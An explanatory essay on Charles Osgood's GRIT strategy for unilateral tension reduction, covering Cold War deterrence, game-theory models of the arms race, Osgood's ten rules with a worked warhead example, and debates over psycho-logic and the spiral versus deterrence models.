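# Graduated reciprocation in tension reduction: Osgood's alternative to deterrence, the 1963 test and AI competition

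## Deterrence, the arms race and the prisoner's dilemma

Graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT) is a strategy in which one side in an arms race tries to start reversing it alone. That side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out without waiting for an agreement, and invites the other side to respond in kind. If the other side does, the first side takes larger steps. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed GRIT as a US policy towards the Soviet Union in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*.

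Osgood (1916–1991) taught at the University of Illinois and became known for measuring the emotional meaning of words. He was president of the American Psychological Association in 1963–64 and, as the nonproliferation researcher Sarah Bidgood notes, sat on an advisory board of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1964 to 1971. Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist then at Columbia University, argued for similar steps in the same years. In a 1967 article, "The Kennedy Experiment", he interpreted the gestures Washington and Moscow exchanged in the second half of 1963 as a real-world test of the idea.

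A government that limits its arms first, without an agreement, may lead its rival to do the same or may give the rival an advantage. Much depends on why the two sides are arming. A one-sided concession helps the rival if each side wants above all to get ahead, but it might remove some of the reason for arming if each side arms mainly because it fears the other. Psychologists have tried to settle the question in the laboratory, and historians still argue over what happened in 1963. The same question now arises in the competition over advanced AI, among states and among companies.

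### Deterrence around 1960

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the potential attacker expect to lose too much from it. Bernard Brodie, one of the first civilian nuclear strategists, wrote in 1946 that the military had until then existed chiefly to win wars: "From now on, its chief purpose must be to avert them." Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, calls this probably the most quoted sentence in the field of national security.

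By the late 1950s both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and many people in public life thought that this alone made a general war close to impossible. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had compared the two countries to scorpions in a bottle. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) of the RAND Corporation, a think tank funded by the US Air Force, argued that deterrence depends on the force a country would have left after an enemy's first strike, not the force it starts with. A journalist had claimed that ten American bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles, since only a madman would risk ten such explosions. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never arrive. Even if the bombers were at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything except being inside the bomb crater, he put a bomber's chance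 of surviving the attack at about one in a million.

Surviving an attack was only one of the six hurdles Wohlstetter listed for a retaliatory force. The force also has to run for years in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents. After an attack, someone must still be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The bombers or missiles must then reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. Strategists call the ability to do all this a secure second strike. Wohlstetter expected two new missiles, the submarine-launched Polaris and the solid-fuelled Minuteman, to become important parts of such a force, but he warned against treating either as a complete answer.

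The idea soon entered official language. In his defence budget message of March 1961, President Kennedy told Congress that American forces must make clear to any aggressor that enough of them would survive a first strike and penetrate his defences. The war plans were much cruder. The first comprehensive American plan for nuclear war dates from 1960, and top commanders and White House scientists objected to its destructiveness, according to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007). The Naval History and Heritage Command cites a 1961 estimate that carrying out the full plan would kill 285 million people in the Soviet Union and China. It adds that the United States had no detailed national policy on using nuclear weapons until 1974.

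### The arms race as a prisoner's dilemma

A state would want some nuclear weapons that can survive an attack so that it could launch a second strike, but this does not explain why two states keep building weapons long after each can ruin the other. The usual explanation comes from game theory. A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that expresses how much a player wants an outcome, all things considered. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own, and it need not be good for any player.

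The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in game theory, takes its name from a story about two prisoners interrogated separately. If both keep silent, both get light sentences; if both confess, both get harsher ones; and if only one confesses, the one who kept silent gets the harshest sentence. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if they had kept silent. Wilson (2019) writes in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, a history of the idea of nuclear stability, that this game seemed to many defence intellectuals to capture the standoff between the superpowers.

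Now suppose the players are two states, A and B, and each can either restrain itself or build more weapons. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains itself | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Building is A's best choice whatever B does. If B restrains itself, A gets 5 from building and 3 from restraint. If B builds, A gets 1 from building and 0 from restraint. The same reasoning holds for B, so both build and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get from joint restraint. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium, because either state could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by building.

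Trusting B more would not give A a reason to restrain itself. Let p be the probability A assigns to B's restraint. A's expected payoff is 3p if it restrains itself and 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, if it builds. Building has the higher payoff for every p, and the gap widens as A grows more confident of B's restraint, because A gains more by building when B restrains itself than when B builds. This assumes that the two states choose only once. If they expect to meet repeatedly, each can base its later choices on what the other did earlier, and building is no longer necessarily the better choice.

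### The assurance game and the security dilemma

Swapping the top two payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma turns it into an assurance game, where each state likes joint restraint best, even more than being the only one to build. A state might prefer restraint because weapons are expensive or because a frightened rival is dangerous.

| Assurance game | B restrains itself | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
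| **A builds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains itself, A does best by restraining itself too, getting a payoff of 4 rather than 3. If B builds, A does best by building, getting 2 rather than 0. So the game has two equilibria in which each state makes a definite choice: joint restraint and joint build-up. Both states prefer joint restraint, but they can get stuck in the build-up because neither gains by stopping alone.

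Here the better choice depends on confidence. With p as before, A's expected payoff is 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, from building, so restraint is better only if p is above two thirds. A state that prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, and thinks its rival is somewhat more likely than not to want the same, will still build.

The political scientist Robert Jervis made this game familiar to students of international politics. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he took it from Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, in which the hunters all eat well if everyone helps to trap the stag, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. He thought the fear of being exploited was the main obstacle to cooperation between states, and the table shows how strong its effect is. If the payoff for restraining oneself alone rose from 0 to 1, the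 confidence that A needs would fall from two thirds to one half. A secure second strike has a similar effect, because a state that can absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate loses less if its trust turns out to be misplaced. It can therefore wait to see what the other side does. Jervis also warned that when only one state is invulnerable, it may use its safety as a base for exploiting the rest.

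The real situation is also harder than the hunters' because of what Jervis and others call the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Householders can put bars on their windows without making their neighbours less safe, but Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy threatened every other country with a coast or colonies.

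American bombers posed the same problem in the 1950s. To keep the Soviet Union from catching them on the ground, the Strategic Air Command had up to a third of them on fifteen-minute alert by October 1957. It also adopted a procedure Wohlstetter had recommended for launching them on an uncertain warning. The crews would fly to a set point and continue only if they received a special order. According to Wilson, when the command's chief explained this to the National Security Council in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets might mistake such a flight for a real attack and launch their own. That same month, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described a scenario in which two bomber fleets sighted each other over the Arctic and each concluded that war had begun.

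It is often hard to tell which of the two games a pair of states is playing. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a lot of money for nothing. The author favoured building, but never considered the possibility that neither country would build. Without knowing how Britain ranked that outcome, we cannot tell whether it faced a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

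Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that both games are usually inadequate models of the problem that writers use them to explain, and that a security dilemma need not have the consequences people ascribe to it. A single pair of simultaneous choices certainly leaves out much of an arms race that ran for decades. The tables are still useful for describing the disagreement between hawks, who think the Soviet Union prefers getting ahead to mutual restraint, and doves, who think it does not.

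### How far strategists used such models

According to many histories, American nuclear strategy grew out of game theory. In his standard account, Lawrence Freedman says that until the mid-1960s no serious strategist could do without matrices. In *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, the game theorist Barry O'Neill (1990) calls this a myth. He looked for models from the period that stated their assumptions precisely and worked out each side's best strategy, and found almost none. Game theorists at RAND had mostly studied military tactics. Daniel Ellsberg and Glenn Snyder did publish matrices on deterrence in 1961, but they assumed probabilities for the enemy's moves and calculated the best response, whereas an equilibrium analysis would have derived those moves from the enemy's own interests. A survey of 177 strategists outside government found two mathematicians. Donald Brennan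 of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, estimated that its reports would fill twenty feet of shelf, and that one could count on one hand the pages that discussed game theory.

The main exception was the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) used a payoff matrix to ask whether fear of what the other fears could drive two rational opponents, neither of whom wants war, towards striking first. He used other matrices to analyse trust and promises in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Yet Schelling repeatedly denied that game theory had shaped nuclear strategy. Wilson goes further and traces Schelling's most influential idea, that deterrence can be stable, to the models of national income on which Schelling had trained in the 1940s. Wilson points out that nuclear war would be all but inevitable if the world really were a one-shot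 prisoner's dilemma, and Schelling did not believe that war was inevitable.

O'Neill sets a demanding test for influence, and someone who counts every four-cell diagram as game theory will find more influence than he does. But the order of events supports him. Wohlstetter's group at RAND was recommending protection for the bombers by 1956, two years before Schelling's paper, and strategists then used the idea of stability to justify policies they already favoured. The assurance table entered the discussion of arms races with Jervis in 1978, and most work that treats arms races as repeated prisoner's dilemmas dates from the 1980s, so Osgood had no such body of theory to argue against when he wrote in 1962.

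Osgood instead criticised what he called calculated escalation. In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, Osgood (1983) describes a government that raises the level of threat step by step, hoping that its opponent will be the first to reach the limit of the risk it can bear. The government takes each step unilaterally, and each step pushes the opponent to respond more aggressively if it can. The contest ends in victory, defeat or mutual destruction. Osgood worried about this sequence, in which every move makes the next one worse, and his account of it does not require a payoff table.

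Osgood had said much the same in October 1961 to Tocsin, a disarmament group at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*, he told the students that every Cold War move brought a matching military reaction and confirmed each side's picture of the other as a bogeyman. But he also found some hope in how quickly and reliably the two governments copied each other, because they might answer peaceful steps in the same way. Earlier that year, the Soviet Union had released the crew of an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane, Kennedy had repeated that U-2 spy flights were over, and press opinion in both countries had softened noticeably.

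Osgood still accepted deterrence. He wanted the United States to keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack, and to say openly that this was their purpose. He thought that with this force in place, the country could take small risks to lower tension.

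## Osgood's strategy and its ten rules

Osgood built GRIT by changing only the aim of calculated escalation, so that each step served to lower tension while staying well within the limits of the initiator's own security. He kept the unilateral steps, the pressure they put on the opponent to respond, and the gradual pace. Osgood thought escalating governments had to move gradually because technical breakthroughs are unpredictable, logistics impose limits, and the sense of threat rises and falls. He described the two sides in GRIT as "edging down the tension ladder" towards a political settlement.

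Osgood called the strategy "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction". While doodling at a conference in the early 1960s, he noticed that the initials spelled GRIT. He generally disliked acronyms but kept this one, partly because the strategy would take determination and patience.

The Harvard Crimson reported that Osgood, in a 1961 talk at Harvard, suggested defining an initiative as a military, cultural, economic or diplomatic activity that is peaceful in itself and gives the other side a template for doing something equivalent. For example, the United States might withdraw from some foreign bases, or make its early-warning system work in both directions, to show that it did not intend to strike first. Osgood complained that the government spent far less on thinking up such steps than on paying experts to predict their failure.

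De-escalation needs more careful design than escalation because governments have less reason to reciprocate it. A government that ignores a new threat may be worse off later, but it can ignore a concession without immediate loss and may even gain. In 1983 Osgood set out ten rules for de-escalation. Four protect the state that moves first, three encourage the other side to reciprocate, and three show that the steps are genuine.

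### Rules 1 to 4: keeping one's own security

Under Rule 1, initiatives must not reduce a state's ability to inflict unacceptable nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack. Without that ability, a state that took risks to lower tension would depend on its rival's goodwill for its survival. But Osgood wanted the state to keep only the minimum force that deterrence required, leaving the rest available for initiatives.

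Rule 2 extends the idea to conventional forces. A state must still be able to meet a conventional attack with a conventional response of suitable size, because otherwise even a limited attack would force it to choose between nuclear war and giving way. Osgood wanted the two sides' forces to be roughly equal wherever they confronted each other, but he pointed out that the level of those forces could vary. Initiatives should start in the least tense regions and gradually extend to the most tense, so the superpowers would presumably have left Germany until late.

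Under rule 3, the risk in each step depends on what the other side has done so far. If it has answered in good faith and on a suitable scale, the next step can carry more risk. If it has not, the steps continue at about the same level of risk. Osgood called this the self-regulating characteristic of GRIT. An initiator who ignored this rule might keep taking bigger risks with a rival that did not reciprocate, or offer only token gestures when the rival was ready for more.

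Rule 4 is to vary the type and location of the steps. A long run of concessions on nuclear submarines, or in Europe, would leave the initiator weak in that area. Osgood also thought variety made it easier for the rival to respond. Pushing steadily in one area leaves the rival few ways to answer and may itself seem threatening.

### Rules 5 to 7: getting an answer

Rule 5 requires the initiator to design and communicate its steps to emphasise a sincere intent to reduce tensions. Osgood denied that a government could mix threats and conciliation in the way that military planners sought an "optimum mix" of weapon systems. Threats arouse aggressive impulses and promises arouse conciliatory ones, so each destroys the credibility of the other. A government therefore has to signal a complete change of policy at the start. It must then control the new policy as tightly as it would a war, so that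 no stray manoeuvre or speech contradicts it.

The Soviet troop cuts of 1953–61 illustrate the problem. *Arms Control without Treaties?* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) describes how Nikita Khrushchev reduced the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men, partly because he expected NATO countries to take some steps in return. In the same years he boasted of his missiles, predicted that the communist system would bury the capitalist one, and called for wars of liberation against the "imperialists". The Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda, said that economic conditions had forced them on Moscow, and made no cooperative response. Economic conditions probably did play a major role, but Khrushchev's speeches made the cuts much easier to dismiss. In 1961, after Kennedy had asked for more missiles and called up reserves over Berlin, Khrushchev publicly abandoned the cuts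 he had announced the year before.

Rule 6 is to announce each initiative publicly some time before carrying it out, and to present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tensions. Sudden military changes can be alarming even when they are reductions, and a stated policy helps the other side interpret them. Osgood also ruled out a large, abrupt first step, because the opponent might conclude that the initiator had lost confidence in its own strength, and might then become more aggressive.

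Later experience suggests an addition to this rule. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Bidgood and Revill (2026) advise governments to discuss an initiative privately with the rival before announcing it, so that the rival is less likely to dismiss it as a propaganda stunt. A government could do this and still follow Osgood's rule, as long as it announced the step publicly before taking it.

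Rule 7 requires the announcement to explicitly invite the other side to reciprocate in some form. The invitation makes clear that the process needs reciprocation to gather momentum, and it brings world opinion to bear on a government that does not respond. But the initiator should not specify exactly what it wants, because that sounds like a demand and implies a threat of retaliation if the other side refuses. Osgood believed that nothing makes an opponent more conciliatory than reciprocating voluntarily. The drawback is that the two sides may disagree about whether a particular act was a response. If a government cuts its budget for domestic reasons a month after its rival's initiative, the rival has to decide whether the cut counts as reciprocation.

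### Rules 8 to 10: showing good faith

Under rule 8, a government carries out what it has announced, on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything in return. If it waited for a promise, the announcement would become an opening bid in a negotiation and would reveal little about the government's intentions. Before announcing a step, the government should already have judged from the rival's past answers that it can bear the risk. Bidgood and Revill similarly advise a state to demonstrate publicly that it has done what it said, even if nobody reciprocates or believes it.

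Rule 9 is to continue the initiatives for a considerable period even if the other side does not reciprocate. Osgood compared this to the steady pounding of a nail. Each act may be small, but the pressure to reciprocate builds with each announced act. A rival can explain away a single gesture as a trick or an accident more easily than a long series. Osgood admitted that this rule "raises the hackles of most military men". They have some reason to object, because a rival may accept the concessions without reciprocating and conclude that its own toughness produced them. Collins (1999), in *Reply*, thinks the Reagan administration did this with Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions in the 1980s.

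Rule 10 is to make initiatives as unambiguous and easy to verify as possible. States in conflict suspect each other and keep secrets, so they can misread even an open act. Osgood wanted the meaning of the early, low-risk steps to be immediately obvious. He hoped these steps would gradually reduce suspicion and, with it, resistance to inspection.

The rule matters because unilateral steps usually come without agreed inspections. Bidgood and Revill note that other states must normally rely on their own satellites and similar means, although the initiator can also demonstrate what it has done. In Bunn and Holloway's sample first step, a government announces that it has removed 50 warheads from its missiles and plans to remove more. It promises not to hide the removals from satellites and invites the rival to do something similar. This is close to what Osgood had in mind, except that he would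 have wanted the announcement to come before the removal.

### The 1962 version

The rules changed over two decades. *Clinton St. Quarterly* (1987), an American magazine, quotes six of them from *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. Most of the six remain in the 1983 version, but Osgood had dropped his 1962 rule that the opponent should be unable to predict the kind, place or time of an initiative before its announcement. That rule was compatible with announcing steps in advance, since the surprise ended with the announcement. It was probably meant to keep the opponent from preparing to exploit or discredit a step, a purpose partly served by the later rule about varying the steps. Unpredictability was awkward for a government trying to look reliable, and it would be hard to combine with the private warnings that Bidgood and Revill recommend.

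The earlier rule about persistence was also more demanding. It required a government to continue its initiatives regardless of "events of a tension-increasing nature elsewhere", so a crisis in Asia, for instance, would not justify stopping concessions in Europe. The 1983 rule mentions only a lack of reciprocation.

The six rules that Clinton St. Quarterly quotes do not include the two about keeping nuclear and conventional forces, which come first in the 1983 list. The magazine was arguing for disarmament and may have picked the rules that suited it. But Bidgood also finds a difference between the original criteria and a list of ten that Osgood published in 1980. The later list puts much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side defects.

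That emphasis answers the objection that GRIT is reckless. But the better a government protects itself, the weaker its initiatives are as evidence of good intentions, because a hostile government could take the same safe steps. Bidgood and Revill conclude from their cases that a state hoping for reciprocation should choose measures that require sacrifice and are difficult to reverse. Osgood wanted the early steps to be small and safe, and he relied on taking many of them, on the announced schedule, to make up for how little each one showed.

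### When the other side does not answer

Rule 3 matches the risk a state takes to the reciprocation it receives, which seems to imply that a state that gets nothing back should stop. This is in tension with rule 9, on continuing without reciprocation. Osgood replied that such a state should continue taking steps but keep them about the same size as before.

Suppose, for example, that state A has 1,000 warheads and believes 700 are enough to deter state B, which leaves 300 to spare. A begins by putting 10 warheads into storage. If B responds by storing the same number, A's next step is 10 warheads larger. If B does not respond, A stores the same number again. All the steps are of one kind to keep the arithmetic simple, although under rule 4 A would vary them. The table gives the number of warheads A stores in each round.

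| Round | B answers every step | B answers no step | B answers only the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total stored by A** | **210** | **60** | **110** |
| **Total stored by B** | **210** | **0** | **10** |

If B never answers, A will have used up 60 of its 300 spare warheads after six rounds and could continue for another 24 before reaching the limit set by rule 1. With a step every two months, the whole series would last five years, long enough to test B's intentions, and A would still have its deterrent.

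If B always answers, A moves much faster. After two more steps, of 70 and 80, A would have stored 360 warheads, more than it could spare at the beginning. But B would have stored 360 as well, and its smaller force would destroy fewer of A's warheads in an attack, so A could probably manage with fewer than 700. Osgood relied on this when he wrote that reciprocation widens the margin for taking risks. He thought the relative risk would stay roughly constant even as the steps grew.

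It is harder to see why the risk would stay constant if B never reciprocates, because nothing then widens A's margin. If A starts with 300 spare warheads and gives up 10 at each step, the thirtieth step uses the last of them. To hold the risk steady, A would eventually have to take smaller steps or switch to an area where it had more to spare, such as trade or scientific exchange.

The last column shows a different weakness. By answering once, B gives up 10 warheads and gets A to store 110 instead of 60. B therefore has good reason to answer the first step, as Osgood hoped, but also to stop there. A could protect itself by going back to steps of 10 as soon as B stopped answering, and would then store 70 warheads in all. This would fit the general idea that risk should depend on reciprocation, but Osgood's instruction to continue at about the same level of risk does not clearly require it.

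Full cooperation is also dangerous, because the temptation to behave opportunistically grows with each round. In the first round, B can gain a lead of 10 warheads by failing to reciprocate. By the sixth, after five rounds of good behaviour, it can gain a lead of 60. Bidgood cites Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states, who argues more generally that GRIT has no mechanism to ensure that a state will stay trustworthy as the stakes rise.

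A rival might also use an initiative to gain an advantage. According to Bunn and Holloway, a government following GRIT would not pull back merely because the rival did not respond, but it probably would if the rival exploited its restraint. The two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose B keeps building missiles that it ordered years before A's first initiative. B might say that nothing has changed, while A's generals would say that B was gaining an advantage because of A's restraint.

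Osgood argued that escalation was riskier than GRIT, that doing nothing was also risky over the long run, and that with GRIT the risk "comes in small packages". That is a fair description of each step, but the risks add up if the other side does not reciprocate, and the initiator still has to decide how many unanswered steps it is willing to take.

### How GRIT differs from other policies

Critics of unilateral steps often treated several policies as one. In *Unilateral Initiatives*, written soon after the 1963 test ban, the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz distinguished three. Unilateral disarmament means that one side rapidly dismantles its whole military establishment, or at least its nuclear weapons and delivery systems, whatever the opponent does. Its supporters expect the opponent to follow and consider this less dangerous than a continuing arms race. GRIT calls for smaller steps,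 and a state following Osgood's rules can still retaliate if the opponent does not reciprocate, which a disarmed state cannot do.

Horowitz described a unilateral arms limitation system as a complete programme of arms control that a country imposes on itself. It might decide to conduct no nuclear tests, for example, whether or not it had signed a treaty against them. The country agrees internally on what its forces are for, discloses as much as it can about them, and publishes a timetable for reducing them to a fixed level. It often also announces what it will do if others take advantage. Horowitz thought such a system regulates conflict, whereas disarmament and initiatives both aim to prevent it. The fixed level is the main difference from GRIT, in which nobody knows at the start how far the reductions will go, because that depends on the other side.

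Horowitz placed unilateral initiatives between disarmament and self-imposed limits, and listed five features of them. The initiating side presents its plans clearly to the enemy, and it does not increase military spending on the assumption that an attack is imminent. It keeps each step small enough for the other side to match, and publicises it in advance, in the enemy's own country if possible. It demands nothing in return. Most of this matches Osgood, whose work Horowitz cites. But Horowitz defined initiatives as reductions in a country's own military power, "even if such a dismantling be disadvantageous to itself". Osgood included steps unrelated to weapons, and he set a firm limit on how much military disadvantage a country should accept.

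Horowitz admired the advocates of initiatives but thought they underestimated the opposition at home. Workers in weapons factories depended on the Cold War for their jobs, and he saw no reason to expect them to welcome its end. He also thought it was a conflict of national interests, which goodwill could not resolve. Osgood did expect resistance at home. His first two rules might have reassured voters worried about the country's safety, but none of the ten would have done much for people who feared losing their jobs.

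GRIT also differs from negotiated agreement, where each side knows what it will get before it gives anything up. A treaty is written and legally binding, specifies what each party must do, and usually provides for verification. Osgood wrote in 1962, in a passage that Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, that GRIT was "more like courtship than marriage". The two sides watch each other and take turns leading and following, instead of acting in unison. Bidgood and Revill see advantages in unilateral steps, which are quicker than negotiations and let two states with very different forces each choose the cuts that suit them. The same flexibility makes the steps easier to reverse. Osgood still saw a place for treaties. He thought initiatives could create the momentum that negotiations lacked, and governments could later write the results into an agreement.

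Bunn and Holloway describe an approach between GRIT and a treaty, which they call conditional reciprocity. One government might offer to take 100 warheads off its missiles if the other does the same or something equivalent. This is a bargain, because the first government makes its action depend on a specified response. Bunn and Holloway reviewed American and Soviet experience and concluded that conditional offers had produced reciprocal action more often than other unilateral approaches. They also found that in most of the successful cases the two sides had talked before either acted. Both findings weigh against Osgood's insistence on leaving the response unspecified. He could reply that conditional offers work best between governments that already trust each other enough to bargain, and he designed GRIT for governments that did not.

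The comparison that most damaged GRIT politically was with appeasement. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, an article on British policy in the 1930s, defines appeasement as a strategy of sustained, asymmetrical concessions that aims to avoid war, at least in the short term. GRIT also begins with a concession, but a small one, and larger ones follow only if the other side makes some of its own. If the other side never does, GRIT looks more like appeasement. In the example, A would have stored 60 warheads after six rounds and B none, which fits the definition's "sustained, asymmetrical concessions". But A would still have 940 warheads, and it would have chosen each concession itself instead of granting something B had demanded.

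## The psychological argument

Osgood thought that small conciliatory steps could work because he traced much of the hostility between the superpowers to ordinary habits of thought. His case has five premises:

1. Each side sees the other through psycho-logic, the habit of forcing beliefs into emotional consistency, so that whatever an enemy does looks bad.
2. Fear narrows the options that leaders can see.
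3. Threats therefore confirm the image of the enemy and bring more threats in return.
4. Repeated conciliatory acts that contradict the image weaken it.
5. Lower tension makes larger agreements possible.

The premises about psycho-logic, fear and threats explain why an arms race continues, but someone could accept all of them and still doubt that conciliatory acts would stop it.

### Psycho-logic and mirror images

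The psychologists Robert Abelson and Milton Rosenberg used "psycho-logic" in 1958 for the pressure to keep one's beliefs balanced. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, quotes their definition of balance, in which good things never conflict with each other, bad things never conflict with each other, and good and bad things never support each other.

We can give everything a person likes a value of +1 and everything the person dislikes −1. The link between two things is +1 if one supports the other and −1 if one opposes the other. A pair is in balance if the link equals the product of the two values. Many Americans in the 1960s disliked both the Soviet Union and China, and since −1 times −1 is +1, the pair was in balance for them only if the two countries supported each other. When the countries fell out, Osgood recalled, many Americans found it hard to believe and suspected a Communist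 trick.

Suppose the Soviet Union makes a peace offer. An American who dislikes the Soviet Union and likes peace expects a link of −1 between the two, but the offer suggests +1. To restore the balance, the American can decide that the offer is not really peaceful, that this kind of peace is bad, or that the Soviet Union is not so bad. Only the last changes the image of the enemy, and GRIT depends on making that conclusion easier to reach than the other two.

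Osgood's evidence for psycho-logic came partly from language. People produce "Tom is tall and strong" more quickly than "Tom is tall but weak". Morton Deutsch, a psychologist who studied conflict, reports research more directly relevant to foreign policy in *The Prevention of World War III* (1983). In that research, American students rated an American action towards the Soviet Union more favourably than the same action by the Soviet Union towards the United States.

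If people on both sides think this way, their images of each other should look alike. Deutsch cites a comparison of two American hardliners, Richard Pipes and Robert Conquest, with two Soviet ones, Mikhail Suslov and Grigory Romanov. All four believed that the other country's rulers were united and unchangeable, so negotiating with them was probably a waste of time. Matching images can both be accurate, however, and Deutsch himself thought each superpower was right to see the other as hostile and dangerous. On the hawkish side, Baroch (1982), in the Heritage Foundation's *The Mirror-Image Fallacy*, blamed the swings in American policy on misperceptions of standard Soviet behaviour. He urged diplomats entering new arms talks not to assume that the Soviet Union was like their own country.

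Jervis objected that much of what Osgood called psycho-logic was plain logic. One of Osgood's examples was the Western habit of distrusting anyone or anything the Soviets praised. Jervis replied that someone with reason to think the Soviets are aggressive ought to be suspicious of what they praise. Scientists also fit new observations to what they already believe. This can make them miss a discovery, as when the astronomer Lalande dismissed a reading in 1795 that could have led him to Neptune, but they would get nowhere if they gave up a good theory at every odd reading. Churchill fitted the evidence about the Nazis to his theory just as Chamberlain did, and Churchill's theory happened to be right.

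Jervis also offered a better test for psycho-logic, which is to look for beliefs that support the same conclusion but have no logical connection to each other. Americans who favoured a nuclear test ban tended to think that fallout was very harmful, that more tests would bring only limited technical gains, and that a ban would make peace more likely. Opponents tended to disagree on all three points. Yet the harm from fallout has no bearing on how much engineers can learn from a test. So psycho-logic probably affects opinions about arms control, including those of people on Osgood's side.

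Like Osgood, Jervis thought statesmen more often exaggerate another state's hostility than overlook it. But he added that they might be wise not to correct for this tendency. If trusting an aggressor would do far more harm than an unnecessary arms race, a government can reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid one fatal mistake.

### Fear and threats

Osgood called the effect of fear on thinking "cognitive stereotypy". Once stress rises above some optimum level, a person's strongest habits become stronger relative to the weaker ones. A leader who usually meets pressure with pressure will do so even more readily in a crisis, when a new answer might be most useful. Osgood cited studies in which groups making decisions under stress considered fewer alternatives and tested their ideas less against reality. Deutsch adds that tension makes people concentrate on immediate consequences and see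 their choices as victory or defeat.

This is harder to show in history than in a laboratory. Japan's leaders in 1941 saw a choice between war with the United States and giving up their domination of China, which they equated with national ruin. Fear could explain why they saw only two options, but they may really have had so few, given what they valued. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, argues that a state that finds the status quo intolerable can choose to fight against poor odds without misperceiving anything.

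If Osgood was right about stress, then stress also makes GRIT hard to start, because a government under stress is unlikely to think of an unfamiliar policy when it most needs one, and its frightened rival is unlikely to notice that anything has changed.

Threats confirm the enemy image because governments tend to assume that others can see their good intentions. Suppose A builds missiles because it is afraid of B. B sees the missiles as a threat and builds its own. A knows that it meant no harm and assumes that B knows this too, so it concludes that B must be planning an attack. Jervis thought this mistake was common. He found that states usually attribute another state's unwelcome behaviour to that state's motives, but its welcome behaviour to their own influence. A state using GRIT may therefore mistake a helpful Soviet decision for a response to its initiative when the two were unrelated.

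Deutsch uses the hydrogen bomb as an example. The United States decided to develop and test the bomb instead of seeking an agreement to ban such tests. The Soviet Union tried to catch up, and both countries were soon stockpiling hydrogen bombs. But American leaders believed the Soviets would have tested the bomb if they had got it first. Deutsch thinks the Americans were probably right, so the race might have happened anyway.

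A Soviet example is stronger because it comes from the side that made the threats. Stalin had put heavy pressure on Turkey and Iran after the Second World War. According to Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Khrushchev told a closed party meeting in 1957 that "our short-sighted policies" had driven both countries into the arms of the United States and Britain. He thought the threats had backfired, though he did not say whether Moscow should have wanted less from its neighbours or only pressed them less clumsily.

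### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis complained that Osgood and Etzioni ignored the many cases in which threats had not backfired. In a 1976 book he contrasted two accounts of how conflicts get worse. In the spiral model, a rival is hostile because it is afraid, whereas in the deterrence model it is hostile because it is ambitious, and concessions encourage it to demand more. The table is based on a teaching note, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*.

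| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| **What drives the rival** | Fear | Ambition |
| **What makes things worse** | Punishment, which frightens or angers the rival | Concessions, which the rival takes for weakness |
| **Who misjudges the other** | The state that punishes expects better behaviour and gets worse | The state that concedes expects better behaviour and gets worse; the rival then wrongly dismisses its later threats |
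| **Advice** | Conciliate | Stand firm |

Osgood's premises belong to the spiral model. Jervis thought its supporters disagreed with supporters of deterrence entirely because the two groups viewed Soviet intentions differently. In his opinion, Osgood and the model's other supporters assumed that the Soviet Union basically accepted the status quo and behaved aggressively out of fear of the West, and offered little or no evidence for this.

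The evidence on Stalin's last years does not favour Osgood. In 1946 the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov privately told an American reporter that concessions would only bring the West further demands. Stalin approved the North Korean attack on South Korea in 1950 because he was convinced the United States would not resist, so a clearer threat might have prevented that war. But Osgood was writing about Khrushchev's government, which had already cut its army and regretted some of Stalin's bullying.

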